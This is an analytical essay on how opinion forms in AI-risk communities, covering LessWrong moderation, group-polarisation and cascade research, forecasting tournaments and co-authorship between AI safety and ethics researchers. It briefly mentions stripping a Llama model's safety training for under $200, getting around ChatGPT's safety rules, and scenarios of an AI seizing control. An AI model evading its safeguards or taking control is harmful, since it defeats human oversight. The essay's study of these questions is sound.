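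Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, objected to the policy because he often dictates a rough draft, has an AI tidy it up and then edits the result. As he read it, the policy would have required him to label several of his popular posts as AI-written. The moderators told him those posts were fine and that the detector had given them a score of zero. Some users thought this meant Nanda was being held to a different rule from everyone else. The moderators applied their own judgement, but they said that high-karma users also misjudged their AI-assisted writing, though less often than new users.

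In *A Letter to the Editor*, a new member who looked through the rejected posts to learn the rules described being surprised at how many the moderators had turned down as AI-written. Another user worried about research carried out by AI systems. The people behind it would have to produce good work and then persuade others to read it despite the AI label, and those best at producing the work may not be insiders who are good at persuading. The EA Forum (2026) took a milder approach in July. It had asked authors to disclose their AI use, but some disclosed too much and others too little, so it began testing automatic labels based on a detector's score.

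Knowing who wrote a post doesn't tell readers whether it is right. In the discussion of the March policy, users brought up a curated post about solar storms whose author had used AI for research. The post had passed every test that LessWrong has, but Jeffrey Heninger had shown it to an outside expert and reported that its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had been defending the post tentatively said that it contained more errors than they would have wanted but that its main point still held.

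### What 884 posts show

One team used the release of ChatGPT to see whether the forum's subjects change with events. It collected posts under the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment" from November 2021 to November 2023, covering the year before the release and the year after, and analysed 884 of them.

The team first used a program to sort the posts and comments into 108 topics. They picked two topics that seemed to change around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and closely read 20 of the most upvoted posts and comments in them. They found two ways of writing about risk. "Abstract" posts reason philosophically about a future AI that acts against people of its own accord. "Tangible" posts use evidence about existing systems, and mostly worry about people misusing them. One tangible post, for example, describes how researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from one of Meta's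 Llama models. Because the team started from heavily upvoted writing, these categories describe what LessWrong's voters already liked.

To label all the posts, the team wrote 32 example sentences for each category and used a language model to measure how close each post was in meaning to each sentence. A post's score for a category depended 70% on the closest sentence and 30% on the average of all 32, and each post got the label of the higher-scoring category. Three members of the team then labelled 40 posts by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The classifier matched their final answers on 34 of the 40, or 85%. Before the discussion, the three had agreed with one another about 80% of the time, which means many posts were hard to place. With a sample of 40, the classifier's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

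The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after, though most posts were still abstract. The team found a smaller shift after GPT-4. The shift after ChatGPT remained when they repeated the analysis with only the 55% of posts that the classifier was most confident about. It was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which the team calls medium to large, though by the usual convention it lies between small and medium.

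The direction of the change is believable, but its size is less certain. One of the example sentences for tangible risk is about getting around ChatGPT's safety rules, and no ordinary post would have contained the name "ChatGPT" before its release. A later post about superintelligence that mentions ChatGPT in passing could therefore look more tangible than the same argument written a year earlier.

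The team also checked whether the two kinds of post came from two separate camps. They counted the authors who had written at least one of each, then repeated the count while leaving out more and more of the posts with uncertain labels. The share who had written both kinds fell from 94% with nearly all posts included to 2.3% with only the clearest. The team concluded that most authors take part in one shared debate.

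These figures support that conclusion only weakly. When nearly all posts are included, many are mixtures that could have received either label, so someone who wrote two very similar posts might count as having written both kinds. If only the clearest posts are included, many authors probably have just one left and so can't count as having written both. So the 2.3% isn't good evidence for two camps either.

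The 94% figure is also hard to reconcile with the study's other numbers. The team collected posts by 454 authors, and 94% of them would be 427 people. Even if 39.5% of all 884 posts were tangible, that would be only 349 posts, too few for 427 people to have written one each unless many posts had co-authors. The figure may cover only authors with several posts, who are the most likely to have written about both subjects. A more informative test would take authors with, say, five or more clearly labelled posts and check whether they mix the two kinds about as often as chance would predict.

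Even if it is one debate, it could be among insiders. LessWrong's writers could move from superintelligence to malware without reading or answering anyone outside the community, and the study didn't measure how often they read or answered outsiders. A researcher could find out more by comparing first posts that disagree with the forum's usual views on AI with first posts of similar quality that agree, looking at how often moderators reject each kind and how readers vote on the rest.

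## How discussion among like-minded people changes opinion

Even if moderators let in every good critic, most conversations about AI risk on LessWrong would still be between people who take the risk seriously. The same is true of conversations in a Berkeley group house or among fellows at lunch. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how talking with like-minded people affects opinions, mostly with students and on subjects unrelated to AI. They have found several ways in which sensible people who talk together can become more confident than their evidence justifies.

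### Moving further in the same direction

Group polarisation is the tendency of a group's average opinion to become more extreme after discussion, in the direction it already leaned. The term is confusing because people also use "polarisation" for opinions that spread apart. *Knowledge through social networks* notes that the two meanings often conflict, since a group that moves towards an extreme together usually ends up with less internal disagreement.

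In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni published experiments on what French students thought of President de Gaulle and of Americans. The students were 140 secondary-school boys, according to Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*. They rated their agreement with a set of statements, discussed the statements in small groups until each group settled on an answer, and then gave their own ratings again. *Group-Induced Extremization*, by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, lists the average ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. Opinion of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and opinion of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. Both averages moved further in the direction they already leaned, but only by half a point or less.

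Some later shifts were bigger. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop put racially prejudiced people into some groups and less prejudiced people into others. On a scale from −9 to +9, the prejudiced groups went from −1.10 to −3.01 after discussion, and the others went from 2.94 to 3.41.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a similar experiment with 63 adults in Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples among themselves, and people from conservative Colorado Springs did the same. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. In an earlier working paper, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) add that people within each group also became more alike.

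Researchers most often give two explanations, according to *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017). People in a group that leans one way hear more arguments for that side, including some they hadn't thought of. They also notice which opinions the group admires and shift towards them. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg pooled the results of earlier experiments and found that both effects were substantial, though the effect of arguments was usually larger. Someone who changed her mind about AI at a meetup may therefore well have learned something, even though the arguments she heard came disproportionately from one side.

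People can also talk themselves into a stronger view. Brauer and his co-authors (1995) found in two studies that repeating an opinion during a discussion added to the shift toward a more extreme one. Someone who explains her fears about AI at a meetup every week may strengthen them by doing so.

Lamm and colleagues offered a more mundane explanation for much of the evidence. If four people hold opinions of +5, +2, +1 and −2, their average is +1.5. If discussion moves the dissenter to 0 and nobody else changes, the average rises to +2. The group has become more extreme, although none of its members has. Lamm and colleagues accepted that this couldn't explain everything, because one experiment had found that individuals became more extreme too. But averages can still mislead. If the mean p(doom) in a reading group rises over a term, the cause may be one sceptic who gave in or stopped coming.

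A p(doom) figure also lacks the obvious midpoint that these scales have, so polarisation theory makes no clear prediction until we know what a group's members compare themselves with. A group that averages 15% thinks AI will probably not cause a catastrophe, so discussion might be expected to calm it. But compared with people who put the risk at 0.1%, the same group leans heavily towards doom, and discussion should alarm it further. Even when the comparison is known, as *Frame-Induced Group Polarization* points out, the theory can't readily predict the outcome for a particular group, because pressure to agree and the pull of the majority operate at the same time.

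### One argument, heard four times

Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then hears an argument that, if she weighs it correctly, should triple those odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. Each further argument that is just as strong and independent of the earlier ones should triple her odds again.

| Independent arguments | Odds of catastrophe | Probability |
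| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Four | 81 to 9 | 90% |

Suppose that she hears only the first argument, but from four friends who all got it from the same essay. Her estimate should still be 25%. If she treats each conversation as fresh evidence, she will reach 90%, even if none of her friends lied or reasoned badly. The same mistake can make her too sceptical. An objection that cuts the odds to a third should take her from 10% to about 3.6%, however many colleagues repeat it. If she counts it four times, she will fall to 0.14%.

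The friends' agreement might still be some evidence. If three of them had checked the essay for errors and found none, she would have more reason to trust it. If each check raised the odds by a fifth, she would end up at about 37%, still far below 90%. So she needs to know how her friends reached their views as well as what the views are, but people rarely mention how they reached a view and may not remember.

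Much of this agreement comes from deference, which means adopting a belief because one trusts the judgement of someone who holds it. Everybody defers, and it is sensible for a biologist who is new to AI to do so, but deference causes problems when other people mistake it for independent thought. If Ben takes his estimate of 40% from Ana, and Ana later feels reassured because Ben also says 40%, she is using her own opinion as evidence for itself. Effective altruists know about this problem and often advise one another to keep an "independent impression", meaning what a person would believe from the arguments alone, separate from an "all-things-considered" belief that takes other people's opinions into account. Pooling independent impressions avoids most of the double counting, provided that the group's members can tell the two apart.

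### Facts that only one person knows

Four friends may also fail to tell the student things that would lower or raise her estimate. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best candidate for president of a student body. They wrote the profiles so that one candidate was clearly best, with eight good qualities and four bad ones. When every member of a group read the full profile, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each member read about all four bad qualities but only two of the good ones, with a different two for each member. These groups could have put the whole profile together by talking, but only 24% of them chose the best candidate.

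Facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all four know has an 87% chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows. The members had also formed a preference before they started talking, and they had no reason to think that anyone else's information was different.

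In a discussion about AI risk, the knowledge everyone shares probably comes from the community's reading list. One member may have spent ten years keeping a power station running and have a good idea of how hard it would be for a machine to do without people, which is a reason to worry less. Another may know how little notice a hospital takes of its security staff, which is a reason to worry more. The group could easily talk all evening without hearing either fact. Neglecting what individuals know makes the group's opinion depend more on what its members had in common when they arrived. Because the neglected facts can point either way, this doesn't make groups too worried or too calm in general.

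### Following the people who spoke first

An information cascade is a sequence in which people follow earlier speakers and stop adding evidence of their own. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch worked out the theory in 1992, and Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested it in a laboratory in 1997. Anderson and Holt used two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark ball, and the other holding two dark and one light. They picked an urn at random, and six students took turns drawing a ball from it in private, putting it back, and guessing aloud which urn it came from. Each student heard the earlier guesses but did not see the earlier balls, and earned money for guessing correctly.

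Suppose the first two students both guess the light urn and the third draws a dark ball. She can work out that the first two probably drew light balls, which together outweigh her dark one, so she should guess the light urn too. The fourth student learns nothing from her guess, because she would have made it whatever she drew. He is in the same position she was, and so is everyone after him. Cascades like this formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

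Each ball has a one-in-three chance of being the misleading colour, so the first two students will both be wrong one time in nine. If students go by their own ball whenever the evidence is tied, a long line will settle on the wrong urn 20% of the time. If 21 students instead showed one another their balls and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 6% of the time. Everyone in the line chooses sensibly, but the group loses the information from all but the first few draws.

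When people around a dinner table take turns giving their p(doom), the earlier answers can influence the later ones. The same can happen in a comment thread where readers see earlier replies and their scores. An easy remedy is for everyone to write down a number before anybody speaks. It also helps if people give their reasons, because a reason shares more of their evidence than a number alone.

Bikhchandani and his co-authors stressed that cascades are fragile. A cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can overturn it. The belief that AI could be catastrophic has lasted more than twenty years in these communities, including a long period when most outsiders thought it was silly, so it is unlikely to be only a cascade. Narrower opinions seem more likely to be cascades. When a research topic or a forecast for the arrival of human-level AI suddenly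 becomes popular, a few respected people may have adopted it first, and others may have followed because they assumed those people had good reasons.

### Not hearing critics, and not trusting them

In 2020 the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguished epistemic bubbles, in which people don't hear outside views, from echo chambers, in which they hear them but already distrust the people who hold them. A bubble can form by accident, as when someone's friends all read the same forum, and she can get out of it by reading something else. In an echo chamber, reading something else doesn't help much and can make matters worse. If a newcomer has been told that employees of AI companies will play down the danger because they own shares, every employee who plays it down seems to confirm it.

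*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) reads almost like instructions for this kind of distrust, although Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, plainly didn't intend that. He compared doubts about AI risk with climate change denial. He kept the word "deniers" mainly for people who reject any concern about AI, including concern about systems already in use, though some critics remember him applying it to sceptics generally. He thought "skepticism" a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligence, where the evidence is weaker. But he also defined denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, and wrote that many deniers call themselves sceptics.

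The consensus Yampolskiy meant was largely that of the AI safety community. He argued that other people's opinions should count for less because most commentators are not experts, and most AI researchers are "wrong experts", since knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to make it safe. Others, he said, haven't read the literature or earn their living from AI. Each objection is fair to some of the people it describes, and Yampolskiy was right that companies have misled the public about tobacco and oil. Together, though, the objections leave very few people whose disagreement would count. Those people would have to work in AI safety, and someone who thinks the risk is imaginary is unlikely to choose that career.

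Yampolskiy clearly wasn't cut off from opposing views. He had read enough critics to sort more than thirty objections into six categories, and he described those critics as smart and ethical people. One paper also can't show how a whole community thinks. LessWrong's guide, for instance, allows newcomers to question the site's common views. Critics who explain the whole worry as a religion or a marketing trick have an equally convenient reason not to listen.

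### What a small circle is good for

A group that spends all its time answering outsiders may never develop an idea far enough to find out whether it is good. In 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer models to show that too much communication can harm a research community.

In a typical version of his model, doctors choose between an old treatment and a new one that is slightly better, though nobody knows this. Each doctor uses whichever treatment she thinks is better, sees how her patients do, and shares the results with the colleagues she is connected to. When everyone is connected to everyone, a run of unlucky results with the new treatment reaches all of them at once. They may all drop it, and then nobody collects the results that would have corrected the mistake. When each doctor hears from only two neighbours, unlucky results spread more slowly, so somebody is likely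 to keep using the new treatment long enough to find out that it is better. Doctors in the sparse network take longer to agree, but they more often agree on the better treatment.

Zollman's real-world example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. In 2017, however, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that sparse networks do better in such models only when the problem is hard, for instance because the two options are nearly equal or there is little data. On easier problems, groups in the models do best when everyone talks to everyone else.

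Predicting what a machine much cleverer than people would do is a hard problem with little data. In the 2000s an ordinary computer science department would probably have talked a young researcher out of studying it, and a few mailing lists and blogs kept it going until other people took an interest. Zollman's model supports them less well in another respect, because its doctors treat patients and learn from the results, whereas the early writers on AI risk had nothing to experiment on. Interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean 2024), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger defended the theoretical work of that period, saying that there were no capable general-purpose models to test, so theory was the best anyone could do. He said the best work now is all empirical.

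Zollman's results also suggest that several small circles with a few links between them work better than one dense network. A circle in which everybody reads the same forum is a dense network, even if it has little contact with the rest of the world.

### Seventeen experts and a visit to Berkeley

Disagreement among senior members of the AI safety community suggests that discussion has not made opinion there uniform. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two rejected it outright. Alex Turner, one of the two, thought that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a person had asked it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and worried more that AI would lock in extreme inequality.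 Six thought the most promising research direction was understanding how models work internally, while two were against it.

The experts also criticized their own field. Nine thought it relied too heavily on abstract arguments, mostly from Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular, and four said its members don't think enough for themselves. Turner objected to "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people are "deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring", which would make deference very hard to measure with a survey.

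McLean's method probably made the field look more divided than it is. The sample deliberately included people with different opinions. It included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff were unavailable and whose views several interviewees criticised. McLean also asked the experts to give their own views and avoid deferring to others, which helps show what they think independently but is a poor way to find out how much they usually defer. Everyone interviewed accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could be an existential risk, so the interviews show that people who share this starting point can disagree about nearly everything that follows from it. Newcomers might disagree less, because they have had less time to form their own views.

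In February 2023, a visitor to Berkeley asked people in the effective altruism community there which opinions they found hard to voice in front of colleagues. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about thirty, most of them involved in AI alignment. The resulting 23 short accounts draw on about ten people's experiences and use false names.

"Othello" suspects that a friend's work at an AI company could do anything from nothing significant to ending civilisation. He doesn't mention it, because he isn't sure and it would be unbearably awkward. "Taurus" had doubts about Anthropic taking computing power from Google, but didn't tell his friends there, partly because he might apply for a job at the company. "Seyton" avoids criticising other people's alignment research because the arguments would be long and go nowhere. "Hamlet" doesn't ask questions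 that might sound stupid. "Fang" would like to ask whether effective altruism does more harm than good, but most of his friends and colleagues belong to it, and he flinches from the thought.

Not all of these silences protect the belief that AI is dangerous. If Othello spoke up, others in the conversation would become more alarmed about AI companies. In each account, someone deliberately withholds information or a criticism that the group could use. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment also kept useful information to themselves, but not on purpose. One of the people in Berkeley also complained that rationalists pick apart half-formed ideas before they have had time to develop. If that is common, the community doesn't always give new ideas the protection that a small circle is supposed to offer.

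The visitor chose some of the accounts because they were surprising, and didn't know how typical any of them were. Before publishing them some months later, the visitor asked each person whether they still agreed with their account. They stood by 11 of the 23 accounts unchanged and felt more strongly about 3, including Othello's. They had become less sure of 6 and withdrew 3. One of the withdrawn accounts came from a former organiser who said he used to steer discussions towards conclusions he believed the movement had already approved. People in hospitals and law firms also hold back what they think, so it would help to have the same interviews from somewhere else. Berkeley may be worse than most places because people there have so little other company. One reader who had worked there for weeks at a time recalled that, at nearly every social event, over a quarter of the guests came from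 the reader's own office.

### Worried and sceptical forecasters in one discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice brought together people who disagree about AI risk and recorded their estimates before and after. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. An EA Forum post co-written by the institute counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they were rewarded for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's predictions more accurate.

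Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers hoped experts and superforecasters would converge, but their forecasts remained far apart. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. One possible reason is that participants didn't have enough time, since AI was only one of many subjects and some of them had barely encountered the arguments before.

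The institute therefore ran a second project, on AI alone, in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 people who were very worried and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote to one another, met on video calls and tried to find questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

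The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. If one good argument triples the odds, as it did for the student earlier, the groups started more than five such arguments apart and moved closer by less than half of one. Some of that movement had little to do with the discussion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

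The sceptics and the worried group could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain their disagreement. They also agreed about more than their estimates suggest. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

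Group polarisation happens among people who already agree, so these results don't refute it. They do conflict with what usually happens when people who disagree talk. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes experiments that put 455 undergraduates into groups split evenly between two sides of an issue, and the two sides moved strongly towards each other. The forecasters were also evenly split and had far longer to talk. But the institute had picked them because they disagreed so strongly, and most had probably thought about their positions for much longer than students spend on a question in a laboratory.

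The 11 worried forecasters heard the other side from well-informed people for two months and mostly kept their views. This counts against the simplest explanation of their worry, that they live in a bubble and have never heard the opposing case. The sceptics heard the case for worry for even longer and kept their views too, so it would be odd to treat only one group's persistence as a sign of closed minds. Distrust explains the persistence a little better, though it was mostly distrust of a kind of reasoning. The sceptics doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps help predict the future. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried started from what happened to large mammals when a cleverer species arrived.

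If people hold such assumptions before they ever find LessWrong, these communities may attract people who are already worried more than they make people worried. Polarisation could still add to the worry afterwards, but twenty-two people who had already made up their minds can't show how much. Finding out would require following newcomers, which nobody seems to have done in this way. The sceptics aren't a neutral standard either. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress on tournament questions that have since been settled. Underestimating how fast models would improve at mathematics should make a forecaster less sure that the world changes slowly, though it doesn't make her wrong about extinction.

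When Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds by 2030, one of the most informative for each group was whether its own peers had changed theirs. The researchers think the more likely explanation is that participants would take this as a sign of important news, since people whose reasoning they trust wouldn't change their minds without good reason, though conformity is also possible. Treating peers' changes as evidence is sensible for any one forecaster. But if all 11 members of a group are waiting for the other 10, the first to change her mind will have a great deal of influence, and she would help the others more by telling them what she had learned than by telling them her new forecast.

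## Separation from academic research and from AI ethics

Academic fields rely on peer review to catch mistakes that an author's friends have missed. Journals and conferences ask a few specialists, usually anonymous, whether to publish a paper. Much AI safety research skips this step or goes through it long after people in the field have read it. Safety researchers also rarely write papers with people in AI ethics, although both groups want companies to be more careful with AI.

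### Why researchers skip peer review

David Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, recounted some conversations with safety researchers who worked outside both universities and the big AI companies. Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, had urged them to send their work to machine learning conferences. They gave him these reasons for not doing it:

- They could just talk to each other, and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.
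- They didn't know how to write machine learning papers.
- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to.

Krueger answered that people they had never met might have useful expertise, and concluded that funders should insist on work that outsiders can read. He also made the cynical observation that not publishing protects researchers, because anyone interested in their work has to come and talk to them, and nobody more skilled is likely to show that the work is bad. He added that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

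Some readers didn't believe in the moat. One pointed out that anybody can read the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. Another found two other explanations much more plausible: either writing papers isn't worth the effort, or researchers exaggerate the effort because they find the work boring and frustrating. Both seem more likely than a moat, since a researcher who only posts on a forum risks somebody else publishing the idea and getting the credit.

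Many people in the field also think they have little time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may feel she can't wait that long, and her belief about the future then affects how carefully other people check the evidence for it.

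Machine learning researchers in general also publish before review, by posting papers on preprint servers. By the time a conference accepts an important paper, most of them have already seen it on Twitter. Reviewing is hard and unpaid, and enough reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading conference, has condemned the practice. Safety researchers therefore stand out less for publishing before review than for publishing, in some cases, mainly on their own forum.

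Forums have some advantages over journals. A neuroscientist who had moved to LessWrong commented under *Publish or perish* that waiting for reviewers slows the exchange of ideas terribly, and that experts discuss journal articles in private, whereas everyone can read the comments on a post. Another commenter had worked on alignment full-time for two years without a peer-reviewed paper about it. This researcher sometimes read a neuroscience paper closely, talked to its author, and was told that perhaps only the author's collaborators and referees had read it in such detail before.

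But comments on a forum come from its readers, who may all have missed the same earlier work. Transformer reports that some researchers in language processing are frustrated that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods. One of Krueger's readers found LessWrong users applying the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had thought of it before. A commenter who publishes both on forums and in journals warned that work can easily feel like progress even when reviewers would quickly demolish it. Few reviewers at a machine learning conference will have thought much about how an AI might take over, but they are still less likely than a friend to share the author's assumptions.

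Safety researchers also give up some of the trust that people place in science. Krueger has reported that some established academics see unsupported claims on LessWrong and conclude that its users know just enough to be overconfident. Research inside AI companies has another problem, which peer review wouldn't fix. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers before release, mostly for anything that might look bad. Another former employee, a researcher, said that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

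Some of this criticism may be out of date. A reader of Transformer replied that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tried to attract academics with a conference and a £15 million grant round. The reader added that the institute could fund only half the projects it wanted to in that round. A LessWrong user who revisited Krueger's post two years later also saw a significant shift towards academic publishing. These are the impressions of people in the field. A better measure would be the share of influential safety papers that eventually pass peer review, compared with the share in the rest of machine learning.

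### Counting who writes with whom

Homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar people. One way to measure it is the share of ties that stay within a group. Suppose three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, which makes three ties, and three ethics researchers have done the same. One safety researcher has also written a paper with one ethics researcher. Six of the seven ties are within a group, so homophily is 86%. If the six had chosen co-authors at random, we would expect about 40%, because only 6 of the 15 possible pairs are in the same group.

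The share of ties that stay inside a camp is lower when we count each camp separately than when we count all ties together. The safety researchers have four ties, one of them to the other camp, so 75% of their ties are internal. The same is true of the ethics researchers. The separate figures are lower because each includes the tie between the camps, which the overall figure counts only once.

If we add a seventh researcher who works on both subjects and has written with one person from each camp, the result depends on how we count her.

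| Treatment of the seventh researcher | Ties within a camp | Ties counted | Homophily |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave her out | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Assign her to the safety camp | 7 | 9 | 78% |
| Call her "mixed" and count her ties as crossing | 6 | 9 | 67% |

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller made this kind of measurement on real papers. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences covered machine learning or language processing in general, and three specialised in ethics, fairness or security. They listed 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept papers that contained at least one, and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

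The keywords also determined the labels. A paper counted as pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. The split was 44.6% safety, 45.9% ethics and 9.5% mixed. Authors got their labels the same way, from all their papers combined.

Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers alone. They describe this as four out of five collaborations being between people who work exclusively on one subject.

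That description is hard to reconcile with the labels, because 51% of these authors were mixed. A single ethics keyword in one paper could be enough for a safety researcher to be labelled mixed. The three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation used only two camps and no mixed group, as in the first two rows of the table above. The same is true of the equivalent figures for ties between papers. So Roytburg and Miller probably either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to the nearer camp. If they left them out, the 83.1% describes only the half of these authors who stick to one subject. That half is still divided, since random ties between two camps of this size would give a figure of about 50%.

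Roytburg and Miller write in their summary that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics camps, but their detailed results are about authors. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher who could be linked this way, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, not from the divide between the camps.

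A third result is modest but easier to interpret. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

The co-authorship study left out preprints, forum posts, journals and company reports. People who publish only on LessWrong don't appear in it, so they could be much further from AI ethics than its figures suggest. Many of the people it labels as safety researchers may have no interest in extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, and the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a classifier that fails on a blurred image. The co-authorship study is therefore better evidence about two academic literatures than about the communities that formed around existential risk.

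The AI ethics and AI safety literatures may be getting closer in subject, even if researchers in the two fields rarely work together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The two sets have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Papers in both fields now raise concerns about models nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may also be making abstracts sound alike.

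### The charge of distraction

Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Suppose a company's hiring program keeps rejecting women. A safety researcher might ask what objective the program learned and how to correct it. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask why the company automated hiring, whose past decisions the program copied, and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

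Many people in AI ethics think that talk of extinction does harm. In June 2023 a Nature editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and adds a complaint from the global South that rich countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Some critics also suspect that talk of godlike future machines helps technology companies by drawing attention away from the faults of present ones.

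Engineers complain in return that AI ethicists' demands for "just" or "inclusive" systems may be right but don't tell the people building those systems what to change.

The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms combines several claims that need different evidence. Such talk might make the public care less about present harms, draw money and researchers away from work on them, or persuade lawmakers to write the wrong laws. The claim about money is the most plausible, since a grant can be spent only once. But a donor who funds work on extinction might otherwise have given to malaria research rather than to a study of biased software. People worried about extinction usually reply that the two concerns support each other, because someone who distrusts AI companies for one reason will readily distrust them for another.

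Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject. All participants then rated AI's possible effects.

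People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 in the June one. Their concern about present harms mostly didn't fall, which suggests the headlines hadn't distracted them from those harms. The exception was the May experiment, where they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. In the larger June experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

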